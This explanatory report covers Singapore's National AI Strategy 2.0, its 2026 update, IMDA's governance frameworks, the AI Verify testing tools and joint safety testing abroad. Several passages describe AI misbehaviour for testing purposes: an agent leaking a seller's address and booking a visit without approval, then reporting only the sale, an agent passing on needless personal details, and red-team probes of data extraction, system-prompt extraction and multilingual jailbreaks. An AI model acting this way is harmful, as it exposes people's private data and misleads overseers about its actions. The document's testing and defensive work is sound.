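# Singapore's National AI Strategy 2.0 and its plans for trusted AI and governance

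## What is Singapore's National AI Strategy, and what does it promise on trust?

Singapore's National AI Strategy is the government's published plan for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence (AI). It is a policy document that companies have no legal duty to follow, and its promises are about the government's own work. The first version appeared in November 2019. The second, NAIS 2.0, replaced it on 4 December 2023 and remains the current strategy. In May 2026 the government refreshed its priorities in a document called the 2026 Update.

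The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), called the Ministry of Communications and Information in 2023, leads AI policy. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) produces most of the government's guidance on AI governance, which often refers to AI assurance and AI agents. AI assurance means testing and checking an AI system so that others have grounds to rely on it. AI agents, collectively called "agentic AI", are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a payment account.

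### The 2019 strategy

Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, unveiled the first strategy on 13 November 2019. According to MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled* (2019), it had five national projects, which would apply AI to freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, personalised education and border clearance. It also had five "ecosystem enablers" to support AI across the economy: partnership between researchers, industry and government; talent and education; data architecture; a "progressive and trusted environment"; and international collaboration. A National AI Office, which the government had opened six weeks earlier, was to set the agenda and keep the parties working together.

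The full text, Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, lists four fairly concrete commitments in its chapter on the trusted environment. The government would write governance frameworks for particular sectors, including codes of practice. It would collect technical tools for explainable AI, which show why a system reached a given output. It would develop training and certification in AI ethics for professionals. It would also publish guides to help organisations check themselves against the Model AI Governance Framework, the voluntary guidance Singapore had issued that January.

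In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, worked with the financial industry on principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for automated decisions. Firms then struggled to turn these principles into something they could measure, so MAS started Veritas, a project to build tools for checking models against them. Under NAIS 2.0, the government plans to follow the same sequence for AI in general, with guidance first and tests afterwards.

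### What NAIS 2.0 changed

Officials gave their reasons for a new strategy in OECD's *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), an entry that Singapore's national contact point added to a policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. AI had become more powerful and easier to access. Talent and computing resources were scarce and concentrated in a few companies and countries. Safety worries had also grown, particularly about malicious attacks on AI models and the "inscrutability" of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, which made it hard to judge whether their output was valid, credible or legal.

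The government drew three shifts from this. "From opportunity to necessity" meant that AI was now something people must know, rather than something good to have. "From local to global" meant aiming to be world-leading and joining international networks of innovation. "From projects to systems" meant moving beyond a handful of flagship projects to build up the resources and infrastructure that AI depends on everywhere. Safety is one of the reasons for the new strategy, but the three shifts are about getting more AI sooner, not about safety.

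MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023) lists two goals. The first is "excellence", meaning selected peaks of achievement in AI. The second is "empowerment", meaning that individuals, businesses and communities can use AI with confidence, discernment and trust. The government set itself 15 Actions over three to five years to pursue these goals, grouped under three systems and ten enablers.

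| System | Enablers | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Activity Drivers | Industry, Government, Research | 1–4 |
| People & Communities | Talent, Capabilities, Placemaking | 5–9 |
| Infrastructure & Environment | Compute, Data, Trusted Environment, Leader in Thought and Action | 10–15 |

The strategy covers domestic trust and safety under its Trusted Environment enabler, which contains Actions 13 and 14. Action 15 deals with Singapore's role abroad. Some safety work also falls under Research, where "Responsible AI" is one of three themes the government chose to back.

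At the strategy's launch, Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, explained the thinking behind its trust pillar. He said governments had largely left social media alone and "now, everyone is paying the price" (Wong, 2023, *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*). He thought it was just as tempting to regulate AI too heavily. Nobody yet knew the best uses of such a general technology, he argued, so regulators could not keep up with them, and licensing AI systems only if they were proven harmless would probably stifle innovation. He settled on "a pragmatic balance" of room for experiments, guard rails against systemic risk, and rules that change with the technology.

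The licensing example only weakly supports that conclusion. Hardly any product could meet a demand to prove that it will never do harm, and rejecting such a rule does not settle whether milder duties are justified, such as testing a system before release or reporting accidents. The point about uncertainty supports Wong's case better, but it will weaken as regulators learn more. He also had a commercial reason to care about trust. One of the few advantages he claimed for Singapore, a tiny island without natural resources, was "a trusted eco-system where things work".

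### Action 13: the regulatory environment

*Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), a copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the wording of the strategy's Actions. In Action 13, the government promises a "fit-for-purpose regulatory environment". Its first commitment is to regularly review the Model AI Governance Framework and AI Verify, its testing framework and toolkit, and adjust them to new risks, such as those from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound).

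As part of that review, the government wanted "clear responsibilities for actors across the AI supply chain". Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a customer harmful advice. One company may have trained the underlying model, another may have built the chatbot, and the bank chose to offer it to customers. Each can blame the others. NAIS 2.0 commits the government to clarifying these responsibilities through "baseline guidance" but leaves the division of duties to the frameworks.

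The next commitment concerns research, "particularly around alignment and evaluations". Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and evaluations test what a system can do and how it behaves. The government linked this research to a plan to work with partners on turning guidelines into technical standards, tools and services. For example, a developer can show that a system meets a guideline on robustness only once someone has decided which tests to run and what result counts as a pass.

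The government planned to support this work with regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision. It also planned pilots of watermarking, which puts a detectable mark in AI-generated content, and of model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's purpose and limits. It wanted to develop a domestic Testing, Inspection and Certification sector, made up of firms that examine other companies' products. AI assurance is therefore in the strategy partly as a safeguard and partly as an industry that Singapore would like to have.

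The government planned rules that would be "risk-based, tiered, and adapted" to particular sectors and uses. In the strategy's example, AI that improves a video game needs less supervision than AI that helps a manager choose between job applicants. This approach leaves much to the regulators of sectors such as health and finance, whose rules may then diverge. The government therefore promised a common platform where regulatory agencies could coordinate and share good practice. The trust chapter of the 2026 Update does not mention the platform, so readers cannot tell from the Update whether it exists.

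The strategy makes only a weak commitment on legislation. The government would "consider updates to broader standards and laws to support effective AI use", which does not require it to change any of them. Action 13 ends with a promise to contribute to international discussion of AI governance.

### Action 14: the security baseline

Action 14 promises to "raise the security and resilience baseline" for everyone who runs a system that uses AI. In the short term, the government planned to update cybersecurity toolkits for companies and individual users, with advisories and guidelines on adopting AI securely. In the longer term, it planned to work with private firms on standards and technical solutions for AI security. It also had in mind joint red teams, groups of testers who attack a system to find its weak points before a hostile attacker does.

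Action 14 provides toolkits, guidelines, standards and public education but does not oblige system owners to use them, even though "baseline" suggests a minimum that everyone must meet. A careless start-up may therefore ignore guidance that a careful bank would probably follow.

Neither Action has a numerical target or a deadline. The government did set figures elsewhere in NAIS 2.0, most visibly Action 6's target of 15,000 AI practitioners. Trust is harder to count than practitioners, but the government could have set a deadline for the regulators' platform or the first technical standard. Without one, a reader in 2026 can check whether work has happened but has little basis for judging whether it was enough.

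### Which risks come first

A short passage on risk comes before the two Actions. It covers concerns ranging from fair use and model quality to "fears around the loss of control and existential risks". Loss of control means that people can no longer steer or stop an AI system; an existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Including these two risks is notable for a 2023 national strategy mainly about economic growth.

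The government says it "remains open to engaging with all perspectives" on extreme risks, but its list of what it will do "for a start" does not include them. The first item is that AI systems should be reliable and resilient, with output that is free of bias and error and in line with suitable human and cultural values. The second is to prevent malicious or careless use and to secure models against attack, with scams, cyber-attacks and disinformation as the main examples. Wong's speech followed a similar pattern. He expected machines with "independent decision making", but the dangers he spelled out were deepfakes, scams, cyber-attacks, misinformation and the rare wrong decision with disastrous results.

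"For a start" could reflect a judgement that loss of control was unlikely, or just a decision to begin with harms that were already happening. Research on alignment and evaluations would also be relevant to loss of control, but NAIS 2.0 contains no measure aimed specifically at that danger, such as a capability threshold beyond which a developer would have to stop.

Wong's emphasis has since moved to human control. In a September 2026 social media post, reported in AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026), Wong, by then prime minister, wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight". This is a statement of principle and does not amend the strategy. In the trust chapter of the 2026 Update, published four months before the post, the government does not mention loss of control or existential risk by name, but it does write that autonomous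 systems in high-stakes fields need their own safeguards.

### What changed in 2026

In his Budget speech of 12 February 2026, Prime Minister Wong announced a National AI Council, which he chairs. Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026) listed the other members: Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong and the ministers responsible for health, digital development, manpower, national development and transport. The 2019 strategy had relied on an office rather than a committee of senior ministers.

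Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (2026) gives the council three functions: to provide strategic direction, to commission "AI Missions" in priority sectors, and to "unlock regulations and resources" so that AI solutions reach the market faster. Wong said the missions should help AI develop responsibly and safely. But none of the council's functions is to oversee risk, and the only one that mentions regulation is meant to bring AI to market faster.

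The missions cover advanced manufacturing, connectivity (air, sea and land transport), finance and healthcare, which together made up around 40% of Singapore's economy in 2025. In each sector, the government plans to set out hard problems and attract companies to solve them in Singapore. The finance missions show how these problems can include safety. *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (Low, 2026) reported on 18 November that they focus on preventing financial crime, widening access to financing and making agentic transactions safe. MAS (2026) and the Future of Finance Institute announced supporting initiatives the same day. Gan, who sits on the council, also chairs MAS, so the same person chairs both the regulator that must keep such transactions safe and the effort to promote them.

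The 2026 Update followed on 20 May. It keeps the vision and ten enablers of NAIS 2.0, renames one enabler (Placemaking became Ecosystem Integration) and updates the priority for each. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of MDDI, played down the change in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at IBM Think on Tour Singapore* (Teo, 2026), calling the update a "double click" rather than a "system reboot".

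The wording on the Trusted Environment has changed since 2023, when the headings of its two Actions referred to a regulatory environment and a security baseline. The Singapore government now wants to "enable trusted AI adoption through sustained governance and stronger societal assurance". It promises to keep strengthening "layered" governance, which combines voluntary frameworks, guidance from sector regulators and, where needed, law. It plans to tailor risk management to healthcare, finance, transport and critical infrastructure. It also plans to make Singapore a regional hub for AI testing and assurance, and will invest in safety and security research, partly through new research centres. The centres are part of a public AI research and talent programme of more than S$1 billion for 2025 to 2030, but the Update does not specify how much of this is for safety.

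The government takes a firmer tone on law than it did in 2023. It says it "will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and promises to assess the need for horizontal AI legislation, meaning one law for AI across all sectors. It also defends its practice of first testing its assumptions through voluntary frameworks.

"Societal assurance" is the new element, and the government does not define it. Its measures are research on preventing and detecting online harms, help for people to use AI confidently while watching out for scams and misinformation, and support for workers whose jobs AI changes. These have little to do with AI assurance in the sense of testing. Including support for workers brings employment policy into the trust priority, which makes some sense because people who expect to lose their jobs to AI have a reason to distrust it that safety testing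 does not address.

A campaign to raise confidence in an AI system may succeed whether or not the system deserves it, whereas testing gives people evidence about the system. The online-harms research and the training in vigilance partly guard against undeserved confidence. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) lists the trust priority under "Mainstreaming AI adoption and strengthening workforce readiness", but says that the grouping is only illustrative and that many priorities serve more than one purpose.

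## How do the governance frameworks and AI Verify carry out those promises?

NAIS 2.0 left most of the detail on trust to guidance and testing tools, all of which are voluntary. The Model AI Governance Frameworks, from IMDA and its partners, describe how an organisation should manage AI. Organisations can use AI Verify and the newer starter kits to check how a particular system behaves.

### The editions for traditional and generative AI

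IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator, published the first framework in January 2019 and revised it a year later. It covers traditional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. Its two principles are that decisions involving AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric. Organisations apply these principles in four areas. They set up internal governance that makes named people responsible for each system, decide how far humans take part in its decisions, manage operations, including data quality and model upkeep, and communicate with the people its decisions affect.

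The right level of human involvement depends on how likely a wrong decision is and how much harm it would do. A person may approve every decision, supervise and step in when needed, or leave the system to run alone. A shop can leave film recommendations to software because a bad one does little harm, while a hospital would want a doctor to confirm a diagnosis. The agencies added company examples in the 2020 revision and published a self-assessment guide with it, which kept one of the promises in the 2019 strategy.

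Generative AI did not fit this scheme well. A company that offers a chatbot often rents the underlying model from a developer and has never seen the training data. The model may invent facts or reproduce copyrighted text, and other people may use it to make deepfakes. In May 2024, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, its non-profit subsidiary, therefore finalised an edition for generative AI. More than 50 organisations contributed, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *GenAI & Agentic AI Frameworks*. It has nine dimensions:

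| Dimension | Subject |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Who answers to users when several companies build a system |
| Data | Data quality, personal data and copyrighted training material |
| Trusted development and deployment | Good practice in building and evaluating models, and disclosure of what developers did |
| Incident reporting | Ways to report failures and fix them |
| Testing and assurance | Third-party testing and common standards for it |
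| Security | New kinds of attack on generative models |
| Content provenance | Watermarks and other evidence of where content came from |
| Safety and alignment research | Better methods for making models follow human intentions |
| AI for public good | Access, public services, workers' skills and sustainability |

Many of these tasks, such as setting up a national system for reporting incidents, fall to governments, researchers and model developers. A firm that only uses a chatbot therefore has less to carry out from the 2024 edition than from the 2020 one, which IMDA still treats as the basis for organisations' own practices.

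### The edition for AI agents

IMDA launched the agentic edition on 22 January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. A new edition was necessary because agents can act on their mistakes, for example by booking a medical appointment for the wrong day, where a chatbot would give its user the wrong date. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main harms as mistaken, unauthorised or biased actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. Several agents together can compound an error, for example if one invents a stock figure and others reorder goods based on it. They can also work against each other, as when a customer service agent offers refunds that a revenue protection agent blocks.

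IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. A coding agent that may search any file but change none has considerable autonomy and a small action-space. An organisation can therefore reduce the danger from an unpredictable agent by limiting what it can act on, even if the agent becomes no more predictable. The guidance then covers four dimensions.

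**Assess and bound the risks upfront.** An organisation should first ask whether the task suits an agent. It should consider how sensitive the data is, whether the agent's actions are reversible, and how much untrusted material the agent will encounter. It should then grant only the tools and data that the task requires. IMDA prefers limits in the software to instructions in a prompt. If an agent must not delete records, for example, the organisation should block the deletion tool rather than tell the agent not to use it. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA explains that an agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards in its prompt. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. No user should be able to give an agent more access than the user has.

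The example of Dayos, which sells business automation, shows how much judgement this takes. The company sorted its internal IT requests into three tiers. An agent handles 60% of them, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not touch the riskiest 10%. Dayos considers everything in the lowest-risk tier fully reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing the password again will not recover whatever the impostor copied in the meantime. IMDA leaves the scoring to the organisation, which may follow the method carefully and still misjudge a risk.

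**Make humans meaningfully accountable.** NAIS 2.0 promised clear responsibilities along the AI supply chain. IMDA says that the organisation deploying an agent, and the people overseeing it, remain accountable for what it does. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) describes this accountability as legal, even though following the guidance is optional. The organisation should agree duties on security, performance and data protection with its suppliers by contract, and reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. In the earlier example of harmful advice from a bank's chatbot, the bank would answer to its customer and negotiate the remaining responsibilities with the builder. A small shop that rents an agent on a technology giant's standard terms has little bargaining power, so its real choice is whether to use the agent.

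IMDA accepts that people cannot watch every step of every agent at scale. It wants human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, and for unusual behaviour. Approvers may still trust a system too much because it has worked before, a tendency called automation bias. IMDA therefore suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. These signals are ambiguous, since a low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without looking or that the agent makes few mistakes. An organisation could tell the difference by adding test requests that reviewers ought to refuse.

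**Implement technical controls and processes.** Before release, organisations should test whether the agent completes its task, follows policy, uses the right tools and copes with errors. They should then introduce it in stages and keep monitoring it. GovTech, the government's technology agency, gave coding assistants to its own staff in October 2025, for use only on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It prepared further controls before it began extending the assistants to other agencies. Organisations should also review changes, because even a small change can have large effects in a complex system.

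**Enable end-user responsibility.** People who deal with an agent should know that it is an agent, what it is allowed to do and whom to contact if it fails. Employees who work with agents also need training. IMDA worries that staff will lose the skills to take over from a broken agent, particularly if agents do the entry-level tasks that newcomers used to learn from.

### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

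AI Verify, which IMDA first released in 2022, is a way to check such practices. It has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being.

AI Verify's process checks use documents to establish whether an organisation has taken suitable steps, while its technical tests measure the model itself. For a lending model, a process check might require a record of who chose the measure of fairness and why, and a technical test might compare how often the model rejects creditworthy applicants from different groups. The documents cannot replace the test, because a bank with excellent records may still have a biased model. But the original toolkit had technical tests only for fairness, explainability and robustness, and relied on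 process checks alone for the other eight principles.

An organisation that tests an AI system with AI Verify has to decide which results are acceptable. This makes AI Verify usable in many sectors, but "tested with AI Verify" does not necessarily mean that a system passed. IMDA does not use AI Verify to set ethical standards, and it does not promise that a tested system is free of risk or bias.

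The Singapore government has since extended the testing framework to the risks of generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation also offers Project Moonshot, an open-source tool that tests language models and applications built on them. It combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, with red teaming. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to connect an application, enter its access key and select a risk such as data disclosure. Another language model can grade the answers, which saves a lot of work, but it makes mistakes, so people should check a sample of its grades.

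### From testing models to testing applications

A model that does well on general benchmarks may still fail inside a hospital's booking system. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that tolerance for error depends on the use, and that connecting a model to existing data and software creates more places where something can go wrong. In a 2025 pilot, the foundation and IMDA therefore paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that had generative AI applications in use, across ten industries. One of the main findings, carried by PR Newswire, was that risks often depend on the industry, culture, language and organisation, so testers should involve subject experts throughout.

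According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), the pilot participants asked for more sharing of good practice, standards on what to test and how, an accreditation framework, and more automation. The government has acted on most of these requests.

It turned the pilot into the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where independent firms test generative and agentic applications for the organisations that use them. By May 2026, they had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors. In one case, Knovel Engineering tested an internal assistant at the property company City Developments Limited, which worried that employees could extract data they weren't allowed to see. Knovel logged in through seven user accounts with different permissions. It started with ordinary questions and gradually moved to forbidden subjects, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, then compared the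 answers with those authorised users received. It also gave the assistant partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether the assistant would fill in the rest. These risks depend on the company's own rules about who may see what, so a general benchmark could not have covered them.

IMDA drew on the pilot to develop a starter kit for testing applications built on large language models, and finalised the kit in January 2026. The version described in AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* covers four risks: invented content, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. IMDA's later *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* covers five risks and includes advice on how much to test and what scores are good enough.

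In April 2026, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, the national standards agency, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). The draft, ISO/IEC 42119-8, was still in development in May. The government expects it to be the first global standard of its kind. Common testing methods would let buyers compare results from different testers.

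### The steps of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced three initiatives, including a starter kit for testing AI agents (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026). Testers use the kit to examine an agent's tools, the information it accessed, the decisions it made along the way and whether it stayed within its permissions (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel.

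The AI Verify Foundation also accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation is free and lasts a year. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists criteria that include technical competence, track record, finances and a commitment to do business in Singapore. The foundation accredits each firm for particular kinds of test, but does not certify the systems the firm examines. It warns that an assessment covers a defined set of risks at one moment, so a later update may introduce new faults.

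The third initiative was the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, with more than 20 experts from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI. They will look for better defences against AI-enabled attacks on the infocomm and media sector. They plan to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027.

The taskforce adds to the security work under Action 14. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore issued guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024 and an addendum on agents on 17 June 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the addendum is not mandatory. The addendum recommends "taint tracing", or following untrusted data through a system to see where it could do harm. The government has also built two tools for its own AI. Litmus tests systems before release, and Sentinel provides guardrails while they run.

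### Worked example: the seller's address

At the October launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited an agent that gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. Chee identified it as Meta's Muse agent, in a case from Canada. The following hypothetical example shows how a company might apply the starter kit's four steps to a similar agent. It does not describe how Meta tested Muse. The agent in the example acts for the seller and can read the seller's profile, send messages and add appointments to a calendar.

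To identify risks, the company lists what the agent can access and what harm could result. A home address is sensitive, and disclosing it can't be undone, so the company requires the seller's approval before the agent shares the address or agrees to a visit.

To test the agent, testers set up fake sellers and buyers in a copy of the marketplace. Some buyers ask for the address directly, others say they are already on their way, and a few never mention it. The testers repeat each conversation because an agent may behave differently from one run to the next. If it leaks the address in one conversation out of 50, the chance of seeing at least one leak is about one in three with 20 independent runs and about 95% with 150.

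Testers should analyse an agent's logs as well as its results. At the end of a run, the agent might report that it has sold the bicycle for the asking price and that the buyer will collect it on Saturday. These details are all correct, so a tester who read only the report would pass the agent. But the log shows that the agent looked up the address, sent it to the buyer and booked the visit without asking for approval. Testers should give the log more weight than the agent's own explanation, since IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

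The company blocks access to the address until the seller approves its release, then runs the tests again. After launch, it sets an alert for any message containing an address and repeats the tests whenever it changes the model or the agent's tools.

IMDA's agentic framework includes a real trial in which Google and three Singapore agencies found a related fault. They tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, giving it personal details that the application did not need. The agent included them anyway in a significant number of cases. A careful reader could have spotted the extra details in the completed form, but not why the agent had included them. The testers' step-by-step review suggested that the agent sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to pass on all the information it had.

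### What the participation figures can show

The AI Verify Foundation had more than 250 corporate members worldwide by May 2026. Its membership and the Sandbox's 30 applications are good evidence that the government can bring companies together and that outside testing is practical in many sectors, but weak evidence that AI in Singapore has become safer. Membership does not require a company to test anything, and 30 applications in 14 sectors is about two per sector. Organisations that volunteer for scrutiny are also probably more careful than those that don't. Stronger evidence would include how many applications failed, how many faults their owners fixed, and whether tested systems later caused fewer incidents than similar untested ones.

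The government defends the Sandbox by saying that its lessons go into the starter kit and will inform policy and standards. That is a fair reply to complaints about the small sample, because even a few tests can reveal a bad method, but it does little to address the problem of companies that ignore the guidance.

Independence is another concern because IMDA writes the guidance, while its subsidiary accredits the testers and helps them find customers. The organisations involved also overlap. Knovel and PwC Singapore both appear in case studies in the agentic framework, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* quotes the co-chief executive of Resaro. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a young industry, and it does not show that any test was lenient. The foundation describes its accreditation process as independent and makes firms reapply each year. Publishing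 the reasons for refusals and renewals would let outsiders judge how demanding the process is.

The guidance may also lag behind AI agents. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, has admitted that their errors and risks are "honestly not completely well understood", Fintech News Singapore reported. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reports her ministry's position that current guidelines already apply to agents while it reviews the safeguards. The government is also running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). On 4 November, Senior Minister of State Jasmin Lau told Parliament that the government was still developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and foreign partners, according to AsiaOne's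 *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

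## What does Singapore want to contribute to AI governance abroad, and what has it done?

Companies in other countries build most of the advanced AI models that Singaporeans use, so the government can do only part of its work on trust at home. NAIS 2.0 covers the work abroad under its "Leader in Thought and Action" enabler, which has only one Action, Action 15.

### Action 15 and its reasoning

In the strategy text archived by AGORA, the government calls AI a technology "without a passport", because no country can contain its effects, and describes the international landscape as "contested and fragmented". The United States and China lead in research, innovation and talent, and compete over AI as a matter of national strategy. Singapore cannot set rules for either, but common rules would give it some protection against risks that start elsewhere and spare its companies from meeting different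 requirements in every market. The government therefore wants the discussion to include countries that do not develop cutting-edge models.

Singapore also has a commercial motive. The government says being a reliable partner on AI is important for keeping the country's position as a "trusted hub", the same advantage Wong claimed when he launched the strategy.

Under Action 15, the government planned to run technical projects with selected governments and companies, support international forums, and help countries with less experience of AI. It aims to "start small and move quickly" with like-minded partners, then use the results to work towards wider agreements. For example, two governments could agree on how to test a chatbot in their own languages, publish the method and invite others to use it. This is much faster than waiting for nearly 200 states to agree. But countries that join later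 find many of the choices already made, which fits poorly with the aim of including them.

Like the two Actions on trust at home, Action 15 has no numerical target or deadline. One of its aims, more "international mindshare" for practical, risk-based approaches, would be hard to measure. In 2023, the government wanted Singapore to be a "global pace-setter", but in the 2026 Update it presents the country mainly as a place where partners can meet "across divides". It argues that such places have become more valuable as rivalry over technology has sharpened and governments have chosen different ways to regulate AI.

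### The scientific exchanges

The government started the Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023. In April 2025, it used the conference to host an International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, attended by more than 100 experts from 11 countries. The exchange produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which sets out the technical problems its contributors think researchers worldwide should work on.

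The Consensus covers three areas of research. Research on risk assessment should find out how likely and severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities or could escape human control. Research on development should produce systems that are trustworthy from the start, which requires ways to specify what a system should do and verify that it does. Research on control should help people monitor a system after its release and intervene if it misbehaves. The three areas work as layers of defence, so monitoring may catch a fault that testers missed.

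The Consensus therefore addresses loss of control more clearly than NAIS 2.0 does. It also identifies research that competitors could share in their own interest. For instance, a reliable test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would be useful to both the United States and China. But agreeing on research questions is easier than agreeing on policy. Two scientists may want better tests for loss of control and still disagree about what a developer should have to do when a model fails one.

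Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026, with over 100 attendees from 12 countries, to identify new priorities in light of agentic AI and other advances. Its supporters were the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI; the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers; and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety. Few governments could bring those three together, so their support is good evidence for Singapore's claim to be a trusted meeting place. The government also notes that the Consensus has been cited internationally. Citations show that people have read it, but it would be much stronger evidence of influence if a research funder or AI company changed its plans because of it.

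### Joint tests with other governments

The Singapore AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University, researches AI testing and safety and represents the country in an international network of similar institutes. The network has run several joint tests, in which members try the same methods on the same models and compare results.

The Singapore institute led an exercise to test language models in different languages, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Teams from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages, including Malay, Cantonese, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). People and another language model graded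 the answers.

The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and the automatic grader also varied in reliability. A developer who tests only in English could therefore release a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language. This matters in Singapore, which has four official languages, and even more in countries whose languages get little attention from the large AI companies.

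In a later exercise on AI agents, the Singapore institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while its British counterpart led those on cybersecurity. The joint tests are probably the clearest example of Action 15's method, since a handful of institutes produced techniques that others can use. However, developers are not required to fix the problems found in the tests.

### Small states and Southeast Asia

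Singapore convenes the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries at the United Nations (UN). In NAIS 2.0, Singapore promised the forum's members help with AI skills and policy, and in 2024 it published an *AI Playbook for Small States* with Rwanda to share members' experience. A year later, Singapore launched the Digital Gateway, a website that collects over 30 of its digital and AI resources for policymakers in other countries. A ministry with three officials working on AI can save months by adapting an existing guide, but a guide written for a rich city-state with strong regulators may require staff and testing firms that the ministry does not have.

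The government seems to recognise this problem. Singapore will chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2027, and it plans to move "beyond frameworks and playbooks" to transferring practical skills and helping countries deploy AI. It has not yet said which countries it would help or how much. The stated priority is also about adoption, so safety may get only a small share of the effort.

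Singapore's regional work extends to military AI. In a September 2025 statement to the UN Security Council, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) supported ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap and a joint statement by the region's defence ministers. The ministry also described Singapore's principles for military AI, which are responsibility, reliability, robustness and safety.

### The agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

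A few companies develop frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. Governments that want to test these models before release need the developers' cooperation or a law that compels it. Singapore has sought cooperation through memorandums of understanding, which normally record the parties' intentions without creating enforceable duties.

IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. They agreed to research agentic AI together and to develop evaluation methods, tools and benchmarks, including some for safety in several languages. They will also share research findings and governance practices. According to TechNode Global, they plan to explore a framework for "trusted access" to frontier models with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other agencies. A joint white paper will cover what governments and infrastructure operators need, and what model providers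 should consider before granting access.

The safety of frontier AI had become urgent in April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic gave the model only to selected firms, so that they could fix their systems first. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reported that IMDA saw early access for trusted partners as one way to strengthen defences. Singapore's agreement with Microsoft does not itself provide such access. Microsoft has its own models and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service, but this does not normally entitle it to share those companies' unreleased models.

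Anthropic signed a memorandum with MDDI on 14 October, pledging technical exchanges with the government on evaluating the company's models for safety and security. The two sides will also cooperate on skills and responsible adoption. The agreement covers incident response as well, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). At the signing, Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann said that when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are", which is a good argument for testing before release. However, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models.

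Singapore can still learn how Anthropic tests its models and examine the models once they are public. It may find faults that the company missed, but users may already have encountered them. The state also has money at stake, because its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is one of Anthropic's major investors. That is a reason to publish the results of any joint evaluation, though it does not show that Singapore would be lenient with the company.

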